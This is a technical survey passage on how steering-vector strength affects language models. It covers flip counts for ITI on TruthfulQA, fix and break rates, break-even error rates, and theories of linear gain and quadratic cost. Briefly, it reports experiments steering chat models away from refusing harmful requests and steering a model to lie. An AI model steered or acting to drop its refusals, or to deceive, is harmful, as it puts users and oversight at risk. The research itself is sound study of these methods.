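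In other work, the effect of steering does not grow steadily across the whole range of α. When Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals and told it the bit, it answered truthfully in 41.9% of the trials where the bit was 1. A push 0.69 times as long as the typical activation raised this to 52.4%, but doubling the push lowered it to 43.1%. Jayabahu attributes the drop to the damage that large pushes usually do, and notes that the full curve fails the monotonic test. Kelkar and colleagues likewise found that sycophancy fell steadily up to their chosen strength but not over the full range. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, where they prove for a simplified model that most token probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as α grows.

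Researchers could limit the criterion to moderate strengths, but they would have to fix the range in advance. Otherwise they could dismiss any drop as damage, and no direction could fail the criterion.

Accuracy follows a similar curve when the added vector is not fixed. Liu and colleagues' own method computes a new direction at each step, the one that most increases a measure of the model's confidence, and scales it to length α. On commonsense questions and school mathematics, the small Llama model's accuracy rose with α and had begun to decline by α = 0.5. The best α was 0.3 for the school mathematics, 0.2 for the commonsense questions and 0.03 for a set of algebra problems. All three values come from the same model and method, with α in the same unit, so the tenfold range cannot come from differences in the definition of α.

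## Helpful and harmful flips counted separately

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) separately counted helpful flips (answers that were false without steering and true with it) and harmful flips (the reverse) for ITI on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

They split the 817 TruthfulQA questions into 45% for training, 5% for validation and 50% for testing, and scored the model on MC1. They ran ITI with Li and colleagues' published code, once at the recommended α = 15 and once at α = 200. They report percentages, but every figure matches a whole number of questions out of 409, so the table gives counts as well.

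| | Unsteered | α = 15 | α = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful flips | – | 26 (6.36%) | 58 (14.18%) |
| Harmful flips | – | 9 (2.20%) | 82 (20.05%) |
| Right both times | – | 112 (27.38%) | 39 (9.54%) |
| Wrong both times | – | 262 (64.06%) | 230 (56.23%) |
| Right in total | 121 (29.58%) | 138 (33.74%) | 97 (23.72%) |

The totals follow from a simple identity:

new accuracy = old accuracy + helpful flips − harmful flips

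At α = 15, accuracy is 29.58 + 6.36 − 2.20 = 33.74%. From α = 15 to α = 200, helpful flips roughly doubled while harmful flips rose ninefold. At α = 200, steering spoiled 82 answers and corrected 58, but the accuracy figure reflects only the net loss of 24.

### How firm are counts this small?

The gain at α = 15 is only 17 questions. Pham and Nguyen give each accuracy score a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, a rise of 4.2 points could easily be noise.

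The model answered the same questions with and without steering, so only the 35 answers that flipped matter for the comparison. Of these, 26 flips were helpful and 9 were harmful. If both kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the gain is probably real for this model and questions like these. The fall below the unsteered score at α = 200 is less certain. There, 58 flips were helpful and 82 were harmful, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

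At α = 15, ITI spoiled 9 of 121 correct answers, or 7.4%. With so few harmful flips, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 14%.

### Fix rates and break rates

Llama 2 originally got 288 questions wrong and 121 right, so there were more than twice as many chances for a helpful flip as for a harmful one. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) adjust for this in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* by calculating two rates. The fix rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong.

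At α = 15, ITI fixed 26 of 288 wrong answers (9.0%) and broke 9 of 121 right ones (7.4%). Helpful flips outnumbered harmful ones by 2.9 to 1, but equal rates would have given 2.4 to 1 because the model started with many more wrong answers than right ones. At α = 200, ITI fixed 20.1% of the wrong answers and broke 67.8% of the right ones.

If steering corrected wrong answers at the same rate as it spoiled right ones, it would still do better than random changes, which would spoil answers far more often than they corrected them. Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer, which counts as neither a helpful nor a harmful flip.

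### How many of the corrections could be guesses?

If steering replaced every answer with a random guess, which is right 22.6% of the time on MC1, we would expect about 65 helpful flips and 94 harmful ones. ITI at α = 200 produced 58 helpful flips and 82 harmful ones, so it corrected fewer answers than random guessing would.

Steering may have scrambled only some of the answers and left the rest alone. It would have to scramble 88% of them to produce 82 harmful flips, since 0.88 × 77.4% ≈ 68%, the observed break rate. The same scrambling would produce about 57 helpful flips, so guessing can account for nearly all of the 58 corrections at α = 200.

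The result is quite different at α = 15. Scrambling just under 10% of the answers would explain the nine harmful flips but produce only about six helpful ones. The obvious explanation for the other 20 corrections is that the vector does push towards true answers.

These calculations use the average chance of a correct guess for every question, although that chance varies with the number of options. They also don't show that the model was choosing at random, because a steered model that always preferred, say, the shortest option could produce similar totals.

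### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of questions a model gets wrong without steering, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Steering corrects a share ef of all questions and spoils a share (1 − e)b, so accuracy rises when

ef > (1 − e)b

or, rearranged, when

e > b / (f + b)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. For ITI it is 45% at α = 15 and 77% at α = 200. Llama 2's actual error rate was 70%, so steering helped at α = 15 and did harm at α = 200. Pure guessing only helps a model that does worse than chance, so the break-even rate for guessing is 77.4%, almost the same as for ITI at α = 200.

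A vector can therefore help a weak model and harm a more accurate one even if its fix and break rates stay the same. If a model got only 20% of the questions wrong, steering with the same rates as at α = 15 would correct 1.8% of all answers and spoil 6.0%, lowering accuracy by about 4 points.

Sakib and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on whether patients had each of 16 diseases, based on their hospital discharge summaries. The published rates and totals imply that the unsteered model was wrong about 13% of the time, so steering had few errors to fix.

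As a control, they pushed every answer in the same direction by adding a constant to the logit for "Yes" and subtracting it from the logit for "No". This is simpler than a steering vector because it changes the difference between the two logits by the same amount for every document. With a constant of 1, the push fixed 1,198 answers, roughly 54% of the wrong ones, and broke 4,015, about 27% of the right ones. It broke more than it fixed because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by almost seven to one. With a constant of 0.1, it fixed 219 and broke 274. They tried four strengths in each direction, and all eight settings broke more answers than they fixed.

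Sakib and colleagues also tested the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues on the same task. It fixed 2.0% of the errors and broke 0.3% of the correct answers. The break-even rate was therefore 13%, about the same as the model's error rate, and the net gain was only three answers among roughly 12,000. Even this gain is probably an overestimate, because Sakib and colleagues chose the method's settings on the test data.

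### Do the rates carry over?

Fix and break rates depend on the model and the questions as well as on the vector. In a more accurate model, a larger share of the errors may concern facts the model never learned, which a fixed vector cannot supply. Its correct answers may also lead the alternatives by wider margins, which makes them harder to overturn. Both rates could then fall, and the break-even rate could move either way.

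Pham and Nguyen also ran ITI on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 36.4% without steering. The Llama 2 rates predict a gain of 3.0 points, close to the actual gain of 3.4. Pham and Nguyen published no flip counts for Llama 3, so its rates of helpful and harmful flips could still be quite different from Llama 2's. For the Qwen2.5-7B model that Zhan and colleagues steered, the same calculation predicts a gain of 2.4 points, but ITI lowered its score by almost 16.

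The rates can also differ between tasks for a single model. Sakib and colleagues' own method decides for each document whether to shift the answer. On diabetes, it fixed 39.3% of the model's errors and broke 0.2% of its correct answers, a net gain of 77 answers. On venous insufficiency, it fixed 4.0% and broke 5.4%, a net loss of 39. They link such differences in net gain to how many errors the model makes on each disease, but their figures imply that it was wrong about 18% of the time on both.

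### A web agent that invents buttons

The most favourable flip counts come from a study of web agents, language models that operate websites. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live sites. At each step, their program listed the actions available on the page and prompted the model to choose one.

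The model often made up an action instead. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. Of the 2,071 actions in the study, 32.6% were invented.

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether an action would be invented, then steered along the probe's weights towards "valid". They rescaled the vector to length 1, so α is the length of the added vector. The best vector came from layer 17, at the point where the model begins to write its choice of page element. The first two columns of rates below are theirs, and the other two are calculated from those rates and the 32.6% error rate.

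| α | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even error rate | Invented actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 0% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 38.2% | 37.0% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | 100% | 97.9% |

Out of 1,000 actions, 326 are invented without steering. At α = 40, steering would fix 278 of these and break 47 of the 674 valid ones, leaving 95 invented. At α = 20, the net result is almost as good and steering would break fewer than half as many valid actions, so α = 20 would be the better choice for anyone who considers a new error worse than an uncorrected one.

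At α = 60, the vector still fixes almost half of the web agent's errors, but steering has become harmful overall. At α = 80, it fixes none, because the agent has to write out the name of a page element, and scrambled text almost never matches one that exists. On a multiple-choice test, a damaged model can still appear to correct errors, because a random choice from a short list is sometimes right. This is why ITI at α = 200 still "fixed" 20% of Llama 2's errors.

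The 85% figure probably overstates what steering could do for factual errors. The agent's prompt already lists every valid action, so the model only has to copy one, whereas it has to know the answer to a factual question. An action also counts as fixed if it is on the list, even if it does nothing to advance the task.

The sample is also small. The published rates fit about 41 invented and 129 valid actions, so the 85.4% fix rate is 35 out of 41. It is also the highest among 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. The other positions did much worse. A vector from the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of the errors, and the strength that achieved this also broke 10.8% of the valid actions.

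Aghzal and colleagues then reused the best vector after changing the format of the actions in the prompt from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list. At α = 40, the fix rate fell from 85.4% to 58.1%, while the break rate stayed at 7.0%. At α = 20, the fix rate fell from 75.6% to 41.9%. If a third of the actions were still invented without steering in the new format, steering at α = 40 would cut the invented share by about 14 percentage points instead of 23. Steering would still be worth using, but it would lose well over a third of its benefit even though the available actions were the same.

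### Flips in reasoning and written answers

When a model samples its answers at random, some flip even without steering. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, measured this in three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering. They took 500 points at which a model had just proposed an answer and let it continue from there. When they repeated the run without steering, about 8 of Olmo 3's correct answers became wrong and 2 of its wrong answers became right.

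They then steered with a vector meant to make the model commit to its current answer. At α = 0.25, Olmo 3 had about 10 harmful flips and 7 helpful ones, so sampling noise could explain much of the flipping. At α = 0.5, there were 85 harmful flips and 5 helpful ones, and at α = 0.75, there were 341 harmful flips and no helpful ones. Qwen 3 showed the same pattern, with 102 harmful and 2 helpful flips at α = 0.5. Strongly steered models often kept writing until they reached the length limit without giving an answer, which counts as wrong. A vector for confidence caused only about 10 harmful and 7 helpful flips in Olmo 3, even at α = 0.75.

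Neither vector was meant to make answers more accurate, so the lack of helpful flips is unsurprising. The experiment is more useful as a warning that small effects can come from random sampling. MC1 avoids this problem because it doesn't use sampling.

Vectors designed to improve correctness can also fail to correct many answers. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, to solve arithmetic puzzles. Probes could predict from its activations whether the final answer would be right, and were very accurate towards the end of a solution. But among 256 test problems, one mean-difference vector corrected five answers and spoiled four. A vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely corrected five and spoiled three. Steering every attention head along probe directions corrected three and spoiled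 seven. With so few flips, none of these net changes is clearly different from zero. Steering more often during a solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a fix rate of zero across seven models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to models with 7 billion, each steered along a probe direction at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single hallucinated answer, so steering couldn't raise accuracy however often the models were wrong. The experiments steered at only one position in one layer, however, so a broader intervention such as ITI might have done better.

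Written answers also allow a third outcome, in which the model declines to answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown". The share of "I don't know" replies rose by 18–44 percentage points for wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently when asked again, but by only 2–5 points for wrong answers it kept repeating. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even on questions where the model had given it in another attempt.

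TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful. Under its truthfulness score, replacing a false answer with "I don't know" would therefore count as a helpful flip, but replacing a correct answer with it would not count as harmful. Flip counts for written answers need a separate category for abstentions. MC1 doesn't need one because the model's answer is always one of the listed options.

### Could a better scaling factor escape the trade-off?

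Pham and Nguyen conclude from their flip counts that steering vectors have a fundamental limit, "regardless of efforts to tune the scaling factor". They argue that a small α changes too few answers to help much, while a large one spoils too many. But they counted flips at only two strengths, and the larger was 13 times the recommended strength.

Other results suggest that α = 200 is far beyond any useful setting. When Zhan and colleagues steered the same Llama 2 model, its MC1 score was already at chance by α = 30. Pham and Nguyen found that at α = 50, ITI badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The counts at α = 200 come from a model that has largely stopped functioning, so we can learn little from them about the strengths a researcher would consider.

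Pham and Nguyen did test α = 50 on written answers, scoring each by whether its wording was closer to the correct reference answers or to the false ones. Llama 2 scored 38.4% without steering, 41.6% at α = 15 and 35.0% at α = 50. Llama 3 scored 43.3%, 41.3% and 41.1% under the same conditions, so even the recommended strength slightly lowered its score on written answers, although it had raised the MC1 score. These results don't include separate flip counts or any strength between 15 and 50.

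The best evidence for a low limit on ITI's gains is Zhan and colleagues' sweep, in which ITI never raised Llama 2's MC1 score by more than 6.7 points. Tuning α therefore probably can't improve ITI's score much more on that model. But the limit applies to a particular set of vectors, and choosing different heads raised it slightly. Pham and Nguyen's own rotation method produced 118 helpful flips and 27 harmful ones on the same 409 questions, so many more of Llama 2's errors were correctable than ITI corrected.

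The web-agent results are also evidence against a general limit. A fixed vector at moderate strength corrected most of the errors and broke few valid actions, and harm exceeded benefit only at higher α. Finding how much a fixed vector can gain before that happens requires counting both kinds of flip for each model and task, at several strengths around the best one.

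## Why small pushes gain linearly and cost quadratically

The web agent's vector helped a lot at low strengths and did more harm than good only at much higher ones. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They argue that the desired behaviour at first improves in proportion to α, while the damage to unrelated abilities grows with α². When α is small, α² is much smaller, so a weak push should help more than it harms.

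### A floor under the gain

Adding vectors at earlier layers changes the final layer's activation, which changes the logit of every token. Wolf and colleagues assume that the length of the change in the final activation is proportional to α, and write it as λα. They also assume that this change separates good answers from bad ones with a margin Δ, meaning that the logit of every good answer rises by at least Δλα relative to the logit of every bad one.

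They score behaviour as B, the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so B runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is the score without steering, then

B(α) ≥ tanh(½Δλα + artanh B₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and artanh is its inverse. (The paper's main text leaves out the ½, but its proof includes it. The shape of the curve is the same either way.)

If the logits of good answers rise by Δλα relative to bad ones, the odds of a good answer grow by a factor of e^(Δλα). Suppose a model gives a good answer 25% of the time, so that B₀ = −0.5, and Δλ = 1. The probability of a good answer is then at least 48% at α = 1, 71% at α = 2 and 87% at α = 3. The first two gains are almost equal, which is the "linear" part of the curve, and later gains shrink as the probability approaches 100%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 2.7% at α = 1, so its nearly linear part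 comes later.

### A ceiling on correct answers

Wolf and colleagues assume that, for questions unrelated to the behaviour, the same change in the final activation does not depend on which answer is correct. Under this assumption, the change shifts the logits of the likely answers at random, so some wrong answers become more likely relative to the correct one and others become less likely.

These shifts don't quite cancel. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 50% and two wrong answers have 25% each. If steering raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2, the first gains slightly more than the second loses, because the exponential function curves upwards. The correct answer falls to 49.5%. Doubling the shifts to 0.4 lowers it to 48.1%, a loss about four times as large.

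The general result is that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T,

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)κ(1 − ε)(1 + ½λ²σ²β²α²)]

Here P(α) is the probability of the correct answer and P₀ is its value without steering. T is the number of likely tokens in the calculation, which together have a probability of 1 − ε (the top ten usually cover about 90%). σ is the standard deviation of the random shifts per unit of change in the final activation. The wrong answers fall into a group that gains on the correct answer and a group that loses. κ is the smaller group's share of their combined probability, and β is the smaller of the two groups' average shifts, measured in units of σ. (Wolf and colleagues use α for κ and rₑ for the scaling factor.)

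The theorem's ceiling does not apply when the correct answer gains on all the wrong ones or loses to all of them. With T answer options, each case has a probability of 1/T, so the ceiling applies only half the time on a four-option question.

A more serious gap is that the ceiling at α = 0 is higher than P₀, because κ can't exceed ½. With P₀ = 60%, κ = ½ and ε = 0, the ceiling is 75%, so the theorem would allow weak steering to raise the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. It only guarantees a loss once the factor containing α² is greater than 2. The ceiling falls quadratically, but the claim that accuracy does too has to be based on measurements.

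### What the Llama experiments support

Wolf and colleagues tested both curves on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the base models towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat models in the opposite direction. None of the vectors was for truthfulness. They made each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting prompts, using the main direction of the differences (the first principal component) instead of the mean. They then added it at a range of layers.

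On 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, the behaviour score followed an S-shaped curve. In Llama 2, α = 2.5 was enough to raise the score from negative to positive for every behaviour. The same vectors lowered the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions in international law, medical genetics and computer science. That probability peaked near α = 0 and curved downwards on both sides, as did scores on a set of programming problems.

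Wolf and colleagues describe the loss at α = 2.5 as "not too great" but give no figure. With their fitted values of λσβ, from 0.33 to 0.66, the factor containing α² is about 1.3 to 2.4 at that strength. If the odds of a wrong answer rose by this factor, a correct answer with a probability of 60% would fall to between 53%, a modest loss, and 39%, a large one.

The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because many other theories would predict a similar curve. In the test on harmful instructions, the model always picked the most probable token, so its response to a given instruction switched abruptly at some steering strength. Wolf and colleagues explain that the average rises smoothly because different instructions switch at different strengths.

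The researchers also measured Δλ, the separation between good and bad answers, directly. They compared the 40 most probable tokens with steering to the 40 most probable without it. This check is partly circular, because steering is bound to favour tokens that it has made probable. Even so, it gave a Δλ of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 3 from fitting the S-shaped curve.

The evidence for random shifts is better. Among the ten most probable tokens for each exam question, the changes in logits relative to the correct answer were roughly normally distributed, with a spread proportional to α. In the chat model, the standard deviation was about 0.5 per unit of α. At α = 2.5, a shift of one standard deviation would therefore change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 3.5.

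### Why most token probabilities rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a different starting point. They analyse a simplified model that learns a separate vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping sets, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one set. A token is more probable after a context from its own set, so a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". They also assume that the trained model reproduces the frequencies in the data perfectly.

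If v is a difference of means, the probability of token z after steering is

p(z, α) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the contexts that have the target concept, minus its average in the contexts that lack it. M is positive for the target concept's tokens and zero or negative for all others.

Here is an invented example with three tokens, in which the target concept is denial.

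| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 5% | 23% | 59% | 84% |
| "Not" | 1 | 15% | 26% | 24% | 13% |
| "Yes" | 0 | 80% | 51% | 17% | 3% |
| "No" or "Not" | – | 20% | 49% | 83% | 97% |

"Not" belongs to the target concept, but its probability rises and then falls because "No" has a higher M and eventually takes over. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising and passes the M of one token after another. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and those with the lowest M lose throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens in it.

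The combined probability of the target concept always rises, as the last row shows. Its log-odds increase at a rate equal to the average M inside the set minus the average M outside it. If that difference were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that softmax gives for two options. The difference changes with α, which stretches the curve a little.

One token's lead over another changes by exactly α times the difference between their M values. The linear formula for the lead, m + αs, is therefore exact in this model, even though the individual probabilities rise and fall.

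*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives the same linear relationship for concepts by assuming that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept vectors. Adding more of one vector then shifts that concept's log-odds in proportion. Measurements on real models agree only over a limited range. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of paired answers, one with a target trait and one without, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The log-odds rose almost linearly at small steering strengths and then flattened.

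### Why the loss has no linear term

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' third result concerns cross-entropy, which for small α rises by approximately

½α² Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the share of the training data with context j, and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M among the tokens that can follow it. The cost is large if the vector pushes likely next tokens by very different amounts. If it pushed them all equally, the probabilities would not change and the cost would be zero.

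The linear term disappears because the changes in loss on individual tokens cancel out. When α increases slightly, the loss falls on tokens whose M is above the model's average and rises on tokens whose M is below it. Over the whole text, the net change is proportional to the model's average M minus the average M of the actual next tokens. A perfectly trained model predicts every token at its true frequency, so the two averages are equal and the net change is zero.

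As α grows, the model's average M rises while the text's average stays the same, so the gap between them widens in proportion to α, at a rate equal to the variance of M. The loss rises at a rate equal to this gap, so its total increase is proportional to α², just as distance grows with the square of time under constant acceleration. In the three-token example, the loss rises by 0.0015 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0062 at α = 0.2, about four times as much.

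A perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. A small step in any direction, including −v, therefore barely raises the loss.

The result doesn't require a perfectly trained model. Adding a fixed vector is the same as changing a bias, and if the model has a trainable bias at that point, training pushes it towards a value where small changes barely affect the average loss. But many models, including Llama, lack such biases, and chat models have had further training that moves them away from the minimum for ordinary text. In either case, the loss could have a small linear term, and its minimum would then be slightly to one side of α = 0.

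Xu and colleagues explain the decline in general usefulness without assuming perfect training. They suggest that a model works well only when its activations stay close to their normal region, and that steering moves them away from it. Their formula for this decline is also nearly quadratic near its peak. When fitted to their data, it gave an R² (the share of the variation explained) mostly above 0.95. But each curve for general usefulness had eight adjustable numbers, so the good fit is only weak evidence for this explanation over the others.

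### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and lying. Each vector was the mean activation on 500 texts about the concept minus the mean on 500 other texts.

The prediction about cross-entropy held up best. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around α = 0. In a separate test, adding a vector for evil also lowered scores on general exam questions as α increased.

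Most of the tracked tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. The tracked tokens were the eight most probable at α = 200, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. Steering at early layers often made tokens unrelated to the concept more probable.

To measure concept probability, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, though those for early layers and Llama 2 were less regular. One curve for the concept "evil" rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Clearer instructions to the judge removed most of the early spike.

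Steering towards lying produced less regular curves than steering towards joy. When the steering towards lying was strong, the most probable tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and even "truth". This suggests that the vector partly promotes words related to lying, which is different from making the model's statements false.

### Calculating the best strength

If the gain is gα and the cost is cα², both measured in percentage points of the same score, the net gain is

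gα − cα²

The slope of this curve is g − 2cα, so the best strength is g/(2c), where the slope is zero. The gain and the cost are equal at g/c, which is twice the best strength, and beyond that point steering does more harm than good. For an invented example, let g = 1.2 and c = 0.04:

| α | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 9.0 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 15 (best) | 18.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 22.5 | 27.0 | 20.25 | 6.75 |
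| 30 (break-even) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 0 |

At the best strength, the harm is always half the gain. Halving that strength keeps three quarters of the maximum net gain and does a quarter of the harm, which is a good reason to choose a strength below the optimum.

The formula also implies that some positive strength helps whenever g is positive, but the benefit may be negligible. The maximum net gain is g²/(4c). If g were 0.1 instead of 1.2, the best strength would be 1.25 and the net gain would be about 0.06 points, too small to detect on an ordinary benchmark.

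We can test the formula on ITI by fitting it to Zhan and colleagues' MC1 scores for Llama 2 at strengths of 0, 5 and 10. The fitted formula gives a best strength of about 8 and a break-even strength of about 16, while the measured scores return to the unsteered level at about 18. By a strength of 30, the formula predicts a negative score, which is impossible. It is therefore useful near the best strength but can't describe a model whose answers are close to random.

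At low strengths, a small fall in accuracy can include many harmful flips. Random shifts flip some answers from true to false and others from false to true, and for small α both numbers grow in proportion to α. If about as many answers lie just on one side of the line as on the other, the two kinds of flip nearly cancel, and the difference between them grows in proportion to α².

Nobody can yet calculate g and c in advance for a real model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the output clearly breaks down, then choosing the remaining strength that best promotes the concept without raising cross-entropy above a set limit.

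### Do the assumptions hold for truthfulness?

Wolf and colleagues' guarantee on behaviour requires the change to favour good answers to the question being asked. If a truthfulness vector did this for every question, every true answer's lead would grow with α, and there would be no harmful flips. ITI produced nine harmful flips at its recommended strength, so the assumption fails for at least some questions.

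Wolf and colleagues also prove a weaker version that allows for steering to make some bad answers more probable too. This version holds only up to a limited steering strength, because those bad answers can eventually outweigh the good ones as the push grows. A large enough push is therefore no longer guaranteed to produce good behaviour.

Dividing the vocabulary into concepts works even less well for truth. "Yes" is a true answer to some questions and a false one to others, so no set of tokens can stand for truth. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, M is the same for every question, so a vector that favours "No" would correct false answers of "Yes" and spoil true ones. Later layers in a real model could make the effect depend on the question, but the theory doesn't include them.

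The assumption that side effects are random also has limits. If it were true, reversing the vector should cause about the same side effects on average. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* as part of a comparison of 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. Some weak pushes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, but the improvement disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the vector. Side effects can therefore have a linear part that depends on the vector's direction.

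If this linear part subtracts d points per unit of α, the best strength becomes (g − d)/(2c). A negative d makes steering more beneficial, but if d is larger than g, no positive strength helps.

Yang and colleagues also found that side effects generally grew as the target effect increased. At the strength with the best overall score, the mean-difference vector raised the smaller model's expression of the target concept by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The concepts were mostly topics, not truthfulness, but the result shows that a push strong enough to be useful may already have large side effects.

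### Worse on ordinary text, better on a benchmark

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering always hurts global performance". Their theorem is about average loss on the text the model learned from. A benchmark is a different and much smaller set of questions, so the theorem is consistent with the gains on TruthfulQA and with Liu and colleagues' finding that a broad range of strengths improved accuracy on reasoning tasks.

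The linear term is zero only when the model's average M equals the average M of the correct next tokens. On a benchmark where the model often makes the same kind of mistake, the correct answers can have a higher average M than the answers the model favours. A small push then lowers the loss in proportion to α.

In the three-token example, steering at α = 1 raises the loss by 0.21 on text where the tokens appear at the frequencies the model predicts. On questions where "No" is always correct, it raises the probability of "No" from 5% to 23% and lowers the loss by 1.54.

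TruthfulQA is much closer to the second case than ordinary text is, because its questions target common misconceptions. ITI also derives its vectors from answers to the same kind of question, which makes a linear gain on TruthfulQA more likely. On questions the model usually answers correctly, the linear term can shrink or change sign, and then even a small push along the same vector can do harm.

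## What happens to activations when the added vector is large

Performance falls with the square of the added vector's size only while the vector is small. At larger strengths, the vector can become longer than the activation it is added to, and the output gradually loses its connection to the prompt. Pham and Nguyen attribute this to the change in the activation's length (its norm), but most later experiments suggest that the change in its direction is responsible.

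### Similar lengths within a layer

Pham and Nguyen compared activation lengths for true and false answers in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lengths varied little within each layer and were similar for true and false answers.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured how much activation lengths vary across 5,918 true and false TruthfulQA answers. For each layer, they divided the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. From the fourth layer onwards, this ratio was 1.7–8.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 14.6% across eight models.

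We should expect vectors with thousands of entries to have similar lengths. The squared length is the sum of the squared entries, so random variations largely cancel out. If an activation consisted of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers, the spread in length would be only about 1.1%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found in seven models that the spread shrinks as the number of entries grows, at the rate this argument predicts. The lengths of real activations vary by more than 1.1%, probably because their entries are neither independent nor similar in size.

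There are large exceptions, such as the 51% spread on TruthfulQA that *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the others. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the spread was 8% among last tokens but 140% among all prompt tokens.

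An activation's length also contains almost no information about whether an answer is true. In the same Llama model, a probe given only the length classified 53.8% of TruthfulQA answers correctly, barely better than guessing. A probe given the activation rescaled to length 1 scored 81.1%, almost as high as the 81.6% for the full activation. The model could still need normal lengths to work properly.

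### How addition changes length and direction

The squared length of a steered activation is

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²‖v‖²

The middle term is negative when h points partly against αv, so a small push can make an activation shorter. If h and v are at right angles, the middle term is zero, the new length is ‖h‖√(1 + η²), and the activation turns by arctan η, where η is Raj's ratio of the push's length to the activation's length.

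Take the earlier example of an activation with length 300 and a mean difference with length 45, and suppose that they are at right angles:

| α | Length of the push | η | New length | Angle turned | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.15 | 303 | 9° | 99% |
| 5 | 225 | 0.75 | 375 | 37° | 80% |
| 40 | 1,800 | 6 | 1,825 | 81° | 16% |

The last column shows how much of h remains if we shrink the steered activation back to length 300.

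When η is small, the angle grows in proportion to η and the increase in length is proportional to η², so the direction changes much more than the length. At η = 0.3, the activation turns by 17° but becomes only 4% longer, which is within the normal variation in length at many layers. When η is large, the angle levels off as it approaches 90°, while the length keeps growing.

### What the later layers receive

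Each later block receives a rescaled copy of the stream. At α = 40, rescaling shrinks the original content to about a sixth of its usual size, and v makes up nearly all of the rest of the copy. Adding v at every token also makes the copies for different tokens much more alike, which leaves attention blocks with less information for choosing which earlier tokens to use.

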